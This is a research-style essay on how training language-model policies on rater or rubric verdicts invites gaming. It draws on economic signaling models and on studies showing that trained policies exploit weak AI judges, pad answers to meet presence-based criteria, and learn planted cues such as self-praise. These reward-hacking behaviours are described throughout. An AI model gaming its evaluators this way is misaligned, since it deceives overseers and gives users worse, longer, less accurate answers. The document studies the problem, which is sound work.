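A policy trained on raters' verdicts is rewarded for displaying the cues they favor, whatever instructions they follow, and those cues may then stop indicating quality. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this happens, mostly using mathematical models of people and firms, such as job applicants and spammers, rather than of AI systems.

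Economists call the general idea Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives this wording alongside the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version indicates how quickly a cue loses its value, or whether another way of judging would stay more reliable under the same pressure.

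### A cue that the policy can simply add

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are sound, and a cue appears in 80% of the sound outputs and 30% of the unsound ones. A rater who accepts every output with the cue and rejects the rest correctly judges 80% of the sound outputs and 70% of the unsound ones, or 75% overall.

Now let the policy add the cue to a share g of all the outputs that lack it, changing nothing else. The cue then appears in 0.8 + 0.2g of the sound outputs and 0.3 + 0.7g of the unsound ones, and the rater's accuracy is

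accuracy = ½ × (0.8 + 0.2g) + ½ × (0.7 − 0.7g) = 0.75 − 0.25g

| Share of missing cues added (g) | Outputs accepted | Rater's accuracy | Unsound share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 75% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 55% | 47% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see it climb from 55% to 100%, although the outputs are no better than before.

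A holistic rater who is right 55% of the time starts 20 points behind the cue rule and overtakes it once g exceeds 0.8. But training on holistic verdicts can make the verdicts less accurate too. If the holistic rater's accuracy falls by L, the cue rule stays ahead while 0.25g < 0.20 + L. A loss of 3 points moves the crossover from 0.8 to 0.92, and with a loss of more than 5 points the cue rule is ahead at every value of g.

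Losses of that size are realistic. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training models on human approval lowered people's accuracy by 7 to 16 points, though the tasks were different and accuracy started higher. Cue rules can also fail quickly. When GPT-4o was given the detail rule, it made the rule useless in one attempt. The better method is therefore the one that loses accuracy more slowly, which may not be the one that was more accurate before training. Experiments with trained models are needed to measure how fast g rises in practice.

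The cue becomes less informative mainly because nearly every output now displays it, while its validity holds up fairly well. Among pairs of one sound and one unsound output, the cue initially separates 62% and favors the sound output in 90% of those. At g = 0.8 it separates only 17%, but it still favors the sound output in 80% of those. Under take-the-best, the next cue then decides most cases, so the policy has more to gain by adding that cue too.

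All of this assumes that the policy adds the cue to sound and unsound outputs at the same rate. If the rates differ, with g_s for sound outputs and g_u for unsound ones, then

accuracy = 0.75 + 0.1g_s − 0.35g_u

Accuracy rises to 85% if only the sound outputs gain the cue, but falls to 40% if only the unsound ones do, since the cue is then a sign of bad work. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends largely on how hard it is to add the cue to each kind of output.

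### When faking has a price

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats judging as a game with two moves. The judge publishes a rule and commits to it. The judged party sees the rule and can then change its features to win acceptance, which it does only if acceptance is worth more to it than the money or effort the change takes. The judge wants to classify everyone as they were before the change.

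Their opening example is the number of books in a child's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. A school could use it to select students, but parents who knew this could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

A judge who knows what gaming costs can allow for it by raising the threshold. Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, a book costs $10, and a place is worth $500 to any family. If the school asks for 150 books, families with more than 100 can reach the threshold for less than $500, so they will. Everyone else would have to spend at least $500 and won't bother. The school gets the families it wanted, although some have wasted money on books. Hardt and colleagues prove that a suitably raised threshold is close to the best possible rule for a broad class of costs. It wouldn't work if books were free, because any family could then meet any threshold.

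They tested this approach on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer who removes a web address loses customers, but one who writes a longer message loses almost nothing, so they set the penalty for changing the word count at a tenth of the penalty for changing most other features. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed penalties were partly wrong. The researchers simulated the spammers' responses, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have reacted.

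The raised threshold works because families that already own more books need to buy fewer to reach it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the general condition that a signal can distinguish able applicants from less able ones only if it is harder or more expensive for the less able to acquire.

In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level y*, and 1 to everyone else.

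- A less productive worker earns 2 − y* after costs by studying and 1 by not studying, so studying isn't worthwhile if y* is above 1.
- A more productive worker earns 2 − y*/2 by studying and 1 by not studying, so studying is worthwhile if y* is below 2.

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, a requirement high enough to deter the less productive workers would also deter the more productive ones.

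Manipulation can therefore make a cue more informative. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight suggest in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2018) that a judge may want to use cues that only the people worth selecting can manipulate. They tested a method that accounts for how hard cues are to manipulate on phone users in Kenya.

Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each worker is, so it can also change the requirement if education stops predicting productivity. Raters often get no such feedback about the outputs they rate.

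### When some are better at faking than others

Spence's condition can fail even when faking is difficult, if the difficulty varies for reasons unrelated to quality. A website may rank high in a search engine because it is useful or because its owner is good at search engine optimization. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) show that as the stakes rise, people's behavior reveals more about their ability to game the measure and less about how they would have acted without the incentive.

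Their model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* shows how a judge should respond. Each website has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ. The search engine observes only a score x and gives it a weight β in the ranking. The website inflates its score in proportion to that weight:

x = η + mβγ

Here m is how easy the score is to manipulate. A heavier weight makes manipulating it more rewarding, so the score contains less information about quality.

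When m is 1 and quality and gaming ability are unrelated and have equal variance, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴, provided the search engine corrects for the average inflation.

| Weight on the score (β) | Share of variation in scores due to quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best) | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (refit until stable) | 68% | 0.32 |
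| 1 (expect no gaming) | 50% | 1.00 |

If a search engine's designers used old data and assumed no gaming, they would choose a weight of 1, which would do no better than ignoring the score. If they kept collecting new data and refitting the weight, it could settle at 0.68, the weight that best fits the data produced under it. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight is lower still. Lowering the weight slightly below 0.68 makes somewhat worse use of the existing information but also discourages gaming, and at first the gain from less gaming is larger than the loss.

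The lower weight is hard to maintain. Scores are more trustworthy at 0.59, so refitting on new data would raise the weight to 0.74, and the search engine has to commit to keeping it at 0.59. A developer who refits a reward model on fresh comparisons after each round of training may similarly give manipulable cues too much weight. In the model, it is better to use such a cue cautiously than to drop it or rely on it alone. With several cues, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weights most on those easiest to manipulate.

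Two of the basic model's assumptions fit AI outputs imperfectly. It treats all manipulation as worthless, and its advice can reverse if the effort produces something the judge values. It also assumes that those being judged differ in their ability to game a cue, but a single policy writes all the answers in a training run. If that policy made every answer 200 words longer, their order by length would not change. A yes-or-no cue, such as having headings, can't distinguish between answers once they all have it. The policy may also be better at faking a cue on some topics than on others, which would make even a cue with no upper limit less informative.

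### Rewarding what the judge can measure

A policy can also neglect whatever the cue doesn't cover. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The more the employer pays for measured results, the more effort workers take away from the other tasks. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, have less reason to encourage curiosity. A fixed salary can then work better than a strong reward for the measured part of the job.

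A single-cue rule is the extreme case because it rewards only one feature. Under the leaflet rule, a policy gets no extra reward for explaining the danger clearly or asking what else the person takes. A rubric can reward both, and holistic raters can reward anything they happen to notice.

Rewarding several things at once also changes how worthwhile gaming is. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish gaming from improvement, meaning effort that raises a score by raising the quality behind it. They give the example of a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour has these effects:

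| Activity | Test points | Homework points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

If the grade depends on the test alone, cheating is the student's best choice. If the test and the homework count equally, studying is best, and with these numbers that holds whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds. This is a strong theoretical argument for rubrics, because grading on both measures rewards honest work even though a student could easily game either one alone.

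Changing the weights can't always make studying worthwhile. Matching what one hour of study achieves takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, 48 minutes would be enough, and no weights would make studying worthwhile. A more complicated rule wouldn't help either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule under which higher scores never hurt can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. Their result assumes that the judge knows how much each activity raises each score. It is also only about incentives, so Sadler's objection that weighted sums misjudge the quality of a work still stands.

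Adding criteria can compensate when gaming gets easier, but only to a point. If gaming earned 100 points an hour on one criterion at a time, and honest work earned 2 points an hour on every criterion, it would take at least 50 criteria for honest work to earn as much as gaming. No number of criteria would be enough against a trick that raised every score at once, such as a stolen answer key. A confident tone that makes a rater more lenient on every criterion would have much the same effect.

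Cutoffs also tempt people to manipulate. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people just short of the cutoff choose manipulation over improvement. Manipulation takes less effort but, unlike improvement, may fail. Moving the cutoff changes who manipulates but doesn't stop it.

Repeated testing can encourage people to improve rather than game the test, according to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026). In a single test of the kind the paper considers, no rule can induce people to improve if improving takes more effort than gaming. Over a series of tests, real improvement lasts and helps again on later tests, which lowers the effective effort it takes. If people keep enough of their gains and care enough about the future, that effective effort can fall by half, and improving can then be worthwhile even when it takes almost twice as much effort as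 gaming. However, the model assumes that gaming has no such lasting benefit, while a policy that has learned a trick keeps it too.

Whether something counts as gaming depends on what the judge wants. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) discuss law students who take golf lessons to fit in at elite firms. The lessons don't make them better lawyers, but the firms may be using golf as a sign of social class, and if so, the test is at fault. In AI answers, a cue that is easy to add can also be part of the answer's quality. For example, a policy can add "ask your pharmacist" to an answer about warfarin, and the advice is useful to the reader even if the policy added it only because it was rewarded.

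### A judged party that pays almost nothing

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) sets out assumptions that most models of strategic classification share. The parties being judged see the rule. A given change to their features takes the same effort for all of them, and the judge knows how much. They make a change only if it benefits them, and they choose the easiest one that works.

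A policy in training often doesn't see the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers people who also have to estimate an unpublished rule from examples of its decisions. A policy gets far more examples than most people would, and it can learn from them without reasoning about what it would gain or lose.

The assumptions about how much money or effort a cue requires are the hardest to carry over. A parent has to buy the books and a student has to study for years, but a language model can add headings or a confident tone with a few extra words. These additions are about as easy to make to an unsound answer as to a sound one, so Spence's condition fails and no threshold exists that only good answers can reach. This is an inference from how language models write, not a measured result, but it suggests that style cues will behave much like the cue in the first example, with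 g rising toward 1.

Training does apply one penalty, the usual one for moving away from the starting model. In that example, 73% of the outputs that had the cue at the start were sound. If the policy wrote more outputs like those until every output had the cue, its share of sound outputs would rise from 50% to 73%. If it pasted the cue onto everything, the share would stay at 50%. Both policies would earn the full reward. If we sort outputs into just four kinds (sound or unsound, with or without the cue), the standard penalty, before the developer scales it, is 0.60 for the better policy and 0.71 for the worse one. The penalty therefore favors real improvement only slightly. Rewarding a cue may still help early in training, while the policy is mostly choosing among outputs it could already write, and may stop helping once the policy learns to add the cue without improving the output.

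Checkable cues come closer to meeting Spence's condition. If a rater checks answer B against the drug's leaflet, the answer can agree with it only by dropping the claim that a small dose of ibuprofen is harmless, which makes it a better answer. But if the rater only looks for the words "according to the leaflet", those words are just another style cue, which the policy can add without correcting the answer. Even a rater who always checks can test only what the leaflet covers, so a policy rewarded only for agreeing with the leaflet could match every line and still give dangerous advice about something the leaflet omits.

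## What models trained on rubrics learned to do

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. It can exploit a judge that misapplies the criteria, or it can meet the criteria as written while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these problems, since a more accurate judge should fix the first but not the second. AI models did nearly all the judging in these experiments and in later ones that built on them.

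### When the judge misapplies the rubric

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Gunjal and colleagues also used, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own AI-generated rubric. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a training judge scored them criterion by criterion. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored answers with the same rubrics but did not affect training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

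When the training judge's score rises, the answers may be better or the judge may be making more mistakes in the policy's favor. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the second effect with what they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they tested the policy on the same 300 questions and listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous test. They then calculated how much of this new credit the reference judges rejected:

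exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 50, and the reference judges unanimously reject 20 of that 50, the rate is 40%. The measure probably understates the problem, because a mistaken credit doesn't count if even one reference judge accepts it.

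| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | strong | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | strong | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, that judge was giving nearly two thirds of its new credit for things that none of the reference judges found in the answers. The reference judges' scores for this policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, which a different AI model graded, also rose and then fell, from 21.4% before training to 29.3% after 200 steps and 27.7% after 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose similarly for policies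 two and four times as large, so the problem isn't confined to very small models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also found that GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores had peaked.

Reward was an inefficient way to teach the model what the rubrics required. When the untrained model had the rubric in its instructions, the reference judges gave its medical answers 0.75, about twice the weak-judge run's best score without the rubric. Many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain, which explains part of the difference.

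Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 mistaken credits by type of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer that had only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or didn't support as required. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. As training went on, the policies apparently produced more answers that set off the same mistakes, rather than finding new kinds of exploit. A human rater who skims could make all of these mistakes too, although the study didn't test this.

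### When the judge is right and the answers get worse

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. With the rubrics, the three AI models used as reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table shows their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

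| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They covered more of what the question called for, but also contained more padding, digressions and mistakes.

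The rubric-free judges had to rate the five separate qualities before giving an overall mark, so their verdicts were not purely holistic. They also had to count false claims and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained policy had developed these same faults. The result is good evidence that the rubrics missed faults a careful judge would care about. It is weaker evidence that raters with no guidance would have noticed them, because people often approve of long, confident answers.

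The reversal was also milder on HealthBench questions, where the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons without ties and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges were never shown them, so their balance can't explain why the judges disliked the answers less. A simpler explanation is that the policy's answers to these questions became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times in the main test.

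A more accurate training judge reduced the decline in overall ratings. In medicine, the rating fell by about 2.3 points after training with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

### Rewarding what an answer includes

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause lies in what rubrics usually ask for. They had an AI model classify 12,956 criteria as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. The warfarin rubric, with 4 of its 14 points for avoiding a false claim, is unusually balanced. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than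 listing all the ways it could be wrong, bloated or beside the point.

Training had the effect this imbalance would suggest. The policy met 27.6% of the presence-based criteria before training and 42.5% afterward, while its success on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria asking for safety disclaimers, which take one sentence and no medical knowledge to write. Criteria that asked for a specific factual statement made up about half of the total weight, but success on them rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

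The researchers also tracked the policy's answers to the same questions through training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of their claims that were false did not rise (−0.01). Longer answers therefore seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations. They trained each policy only once and didn't change the balance of the rubrics to see whether the answers improved. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did test the effect of changing this balance, starting from the same untrained model and using a similar set of medical questions and a newer training judge. GPT-5.4 then compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubrics.

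| What the training rewarded | Average length in characters | Rubric coverage | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2,432 | 22.6% | – |
| The rubric | 9,195 | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| The rubric, with more weight on absence-based criteria | 9,106 | 36.4% | 8.5% |
| The rubric plus two general criteria | 8,457 | 37.6% | 4.3% |
| An overall preference | 3,584 | 27.5% | 65.4% |

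Ordinary rubric training did even more harm here than in the earlier study, and giving absence-based criteria more weight barely helped, so the imbalance in weights can't be the whole cause. An absence-based criterion penalizes only the fault it names. The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, which should cover nearly every fault. But they were yes-or-no criteria, so an answer that had already failed one of them wasn't penalized further for more padding or errors, which may be why they helped so little.

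The last row looks like strong support for holistic judgment, with two reservations. First, the AI judge based its overall preference on rubric coverage as well as on necessity and correctness, so its judgment was only partly holistic. Second, the training reward depended on whether the judge preferred an answer to the untrained model's, and the final test measured almost the same thing, whereas the rubric-trained policies were not trained on that comparison. Rubric coverage was also lower, at 27.5% compared with 35.7%, so some useful content may have been lost along with the padding.

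### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to a different part of the rubric reward, the weighted sum. A policy that gets the most important decision wrong can make up the lost points with minor additions, which is Sadler's objection applied to training.

The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria specific to each case, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. This second set tests whether the answer gets the decision right for the user. In one example, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. An AI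 judge applied all the criteria, but its agreement with physicians (0.62, where 1 is perfect) was close to the physicians' agreement with one another (0.65).

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

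They then kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed other parts of the training. The scores below are for the physicians' criteria.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up separately | 26.0 |
| Added up, with different weights | 25.3 |
| Added up, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 |
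| One overall mark based on the full list | 36.7 |

Changing how the judge combined the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, or slightly more. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length seems to be more a symptom than a cause. Still, every trained policy in the table did much worse than the untrained model, so the weighted sum can explain only part of the loss.

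The result agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single overall score generally trained a policy better than a weighted sum did. But neither study used human raters, and the research in which formulas beat experts did not use the judgments to train a model. So it remains unclear how human raters should combine criteria when their judgments train a policy.

### Where rubric training did not backfire

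Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges also compared answers in four subjects without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
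| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges strongly preferred the trained policy in writing. In science, one almost always preferred the trained policy and the other the untrained model. Rubric-free AI verdicts therefore can't be assumed to match true quality, and a reversal that rests on a single judge is somewhat suspect. The paper suggests that medicine suffered most because its rubrics reward an answer for merely naming things, but it leaves open why writing improved.

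Other studies have also had better results. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges that didn't use rubrics rated answers higher after rubric training. The gains were small (from 0.637 to 0.648 in one comparison), and the judges had a correct answer to compare against and weren't told to consider conciseness. In *RubricArmor* (2026), rubric-trained models beat the original models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat ability. The small training run in *Autorubric* made answers a third shorter while raising the rubric score, so rubric training often makes answers longer, but not always.

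### Planting a cue to see when a policy finds it

In ordinary training, researchers don't know in advance which irrelevant cues a judge rewards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the cues themselves. In their system, called CHERRL, one AI judge scores the answer with a rubric and a second checks whether the answer displays the planted cue. The policy's reward is

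reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't. The researchers can follow the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus without answering better.

Wang and colleagues planted four style cues: certain words, a warm tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each cue separately on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench's medical questions. The model learned to exploit the cue in six of the eight runs. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where the bonus for the cue made up a noticeable part of the reward and the cue had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

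The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues call the ease with which a policy finds a cue its discoverability, and they suspected that it depends on how often the cue accompanies good work. To test this, they looked at answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted an answer as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5. They then calculated an odds ratio. If a share p of the successful answers and a share q of the unsuccessful ones display the cue, then

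odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

A ratio above 1 means that the cue is more common in successful answers. This is cue validity in another form. In a pair with one successful and one unsuccessful answer, the cue points to the right one with probability p(1 − q) and to the wrong one with probability q(1 − p). The odds ratio is the first probability divided by the second, so

validity = odds ratio / (1 + odds ratio)

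The last column of the table applies this conversion to the published ratios.

| Task | Planted cue | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Medical questions | certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Medical questions | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36% |
| Following instructions | certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 52% |
| Following instructions | fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 46% |
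| Following instructions | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 35% |

Within each task, the policy found the more valid cues sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a cue tends to accompany good answers, rewarding good answers also makes the cue more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. If this pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for single-cue rules, because a policy will find the most valid cue first.

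The evidence for this is thin. It comes from six runs, and the order did not hold up well when the researchers repeated two of them with different bonuses. With two of the three bonus sizes, the policy was slower to find the cue with the higher odds ratio, though the two cues belonged to different tasks. The planted cues were also poor, with validities from 35% to 52%, where 50% is no better than guessing. A cue with a validity of 90% would have an odds ratio of 9, far outside the range anyone tested.

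For the planted words in medical answers, hacking also began sooner when the bonus was larger, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Under a single-cue rule, the cue would determine the entire reward, so a policy might find it even sooner.

The researchers saw no hacking when they planted a warm tone in the instruction-following task or a fixed layout in the medical one. They suspect the policy wrote this way too rarely in those tasks for training to reinforce it much. They didn't test this, and they expect that longer training might have led the policy to both cues. A cue's rarity may therefore delay hacking without preventing it.

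### How quickly a discovered cue spreads

Wang and colleagues use the term exploitability for how fast a policy increases its use of a cue after finding it. In the medical runs, the share of answers containing the planted words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. In the instruction-following task, the share with the fixed layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

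The layout was harder to produce than the other cues. When the researchers asked the untrained model to display each cue, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for the words, 99% for the warm tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the layout. This difficulty probably delayed the loss of information without preventing it, because nothing suggests that the layout was harder to add to bad answers than to good ones, as Spence's condition requires.

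Learning to display a cue also used up training that could have improved the answers. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted cue scored 47.4. Policies that learned to exploit the words or the warm tone improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2, but the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. On an instruction-following test, all three policies that had learned to exploit a cue did worse than the untrained model. Some of these policies lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, a general test in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues think the judge may also have favored answers with the planted cues.

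### The missing test with human raters

None of these studies had independent human raters apply a rubric to answers from a policy trained on that rubric, and no such experiment has turned up elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their reference judges against medical and science experts, but those experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies. The judges may be less accurate on answers from policies trained to satisfy a rubric.

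Wang and colleagues came slightly closer. Two of them used the rubrics to score answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the AI judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They divided the work between them, though, and the paper doesn't separate answers written before hacking began from those written afterward. The average therefore can't show whether the difference between human and AI scores grew as the policy learned to exploit the planted cue.

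The closest human evidence on single-cue rules is still the experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which GPT-4o defeated the detail rule after being told about it, without any training. Wen and colleagues' raters judged the outputs of trained models, but they had no rubric or single-cue rule.

Human raters might do worse than AI judges because rubric training can make answers much longer. In Ryu and colleagues' study, the average answer grew from under 400 words to about 1,400. An AI judge can still process the longer text quickly, but a person needs several more minutes for each answer and may start to skim and make the kinds of mistakes that GPT-4o-mini made.

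## What people do when told how they will be judged

The policies trained on rubrics learned what the rubrics rewarded from huge numbers of scores, without ever reading the rubrics. People are usually told the criteria and then get one chance to perform. Psychologists have studied how people use this information in lie-detection interviews and hiring tests, where other people judge them. Economists have studied it with an algorithm as the judge. None of these experiments involved AI outputs.

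Higher scores after disclosure don't prove gaming, because a job applicant who learns that the interviewer is looking for planning skills may describe real skills they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. Disclosure makes scores a worse guide to a quality when it helps people who lack the quality more than people who have it. The most useful experiments therefore compare liars with truth tellers, or check the scores against some other measure of performance.

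### Liars who have read the criteria

Criteria-Based Content Analysis is a list of 19 features that psychologists expect to find more often in true accounts than in invented ones. It works poorly when liars know what is on the list. In a 2000 experiment by Vrij, Kneller and Mann, liars who had learned several of the criteria gave accounts that sounded like those of truth tellers, and two later studies found the same.

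Disclosure had the opposite effect on the Verifiability Approach, in which investigators look for details that someone could check, such as running into a named friend at the cinema. In 2014, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher told both truth tellers and liars that the investigator wanted such details. This widened the gap between the two groups because the truth tellers added more checkable details than the liars.

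A third method, the Strategic Use of Evidence, fell in between. The interviewer has some evidence of where a suspect has been, but asks about the suspect's movements without revealing it. Liars tend to avoid the subject or deny having been there, and so contradict the evidence. In 2016, Luke and colleagues explained the method to some liars, who then admitted more about their movements than uninformed liars did, but less than truth tellers.

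Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, suggest that the two methods held up because they use checkable cues, which depend on evidence outside the statement, while Criteria-Based Content Analysis uses style cues, which reflect only the statement's quality. A liar can easily invent a broken-down bus, but naming a friend is risky because an investigator could call that friend. A truth teller who hears that checkable details count only has to remember more of them. This difference comes close to meeting Spence's condition for an informative signal.

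### A prediction that failed

If this explanation is right, liars should find it easy to imitate any cue that lies in the statement alone. Vrij and colleagues tested this with 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea. About half described a real trip they had taken in the past year. The rest spent up to 20 minutes researching a city they had never visited and then pretended to have been there. The interviewer asked about the trip, played a recording of someone describing a day at a motor race in great detail, and asked the same questions again. Coders then counted three kinds of remark:

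- Complications are events that make things harder, such as faulty air conditioning in a hotel. Truth tellers usually mention more of them.
- Common knowledge details are things that anyone could say about a place, such as that the Mona Lisa is in the Louvre. Liars usually give more of them.
- Self-handicapping strategies are excuses for not giving information, such as having slept on the bus. Liars usually offer more of these too.

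Before the interview, half of the students read part of a research article that explained these differences and gave examples. Liars who had read it still did not sound like truth tellers, although Vrij and colleagues had expected them to, especially if they had also read about the purpose of the recording. In what people added after hearing the recording, complications made up an average of 80% of the three kinds of remark for truth tellers and 64% for liars, and the article did not reliably change this gap. Its only clear effect on the remarks was that readers gave about half as many new common knowledge details as non-readers, whether they were lying or not.

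The experiment was less conclusive than it looks, because detecting a change in a gap takes more people than detecting the gap itself. If the usual gap were 0.47 standard deviations, the average here, and reading the article removed it completely, an experiment with about 50 people in each of the four groups would still miss the effect more often than not. One of the published comparisons is also ambiguous. Uninformed truth tellers did not differ significantly from informed liars over the whole interview, which could mean that the liars imitated them successfully, but groups of about 25 people often produce the same result by chance.

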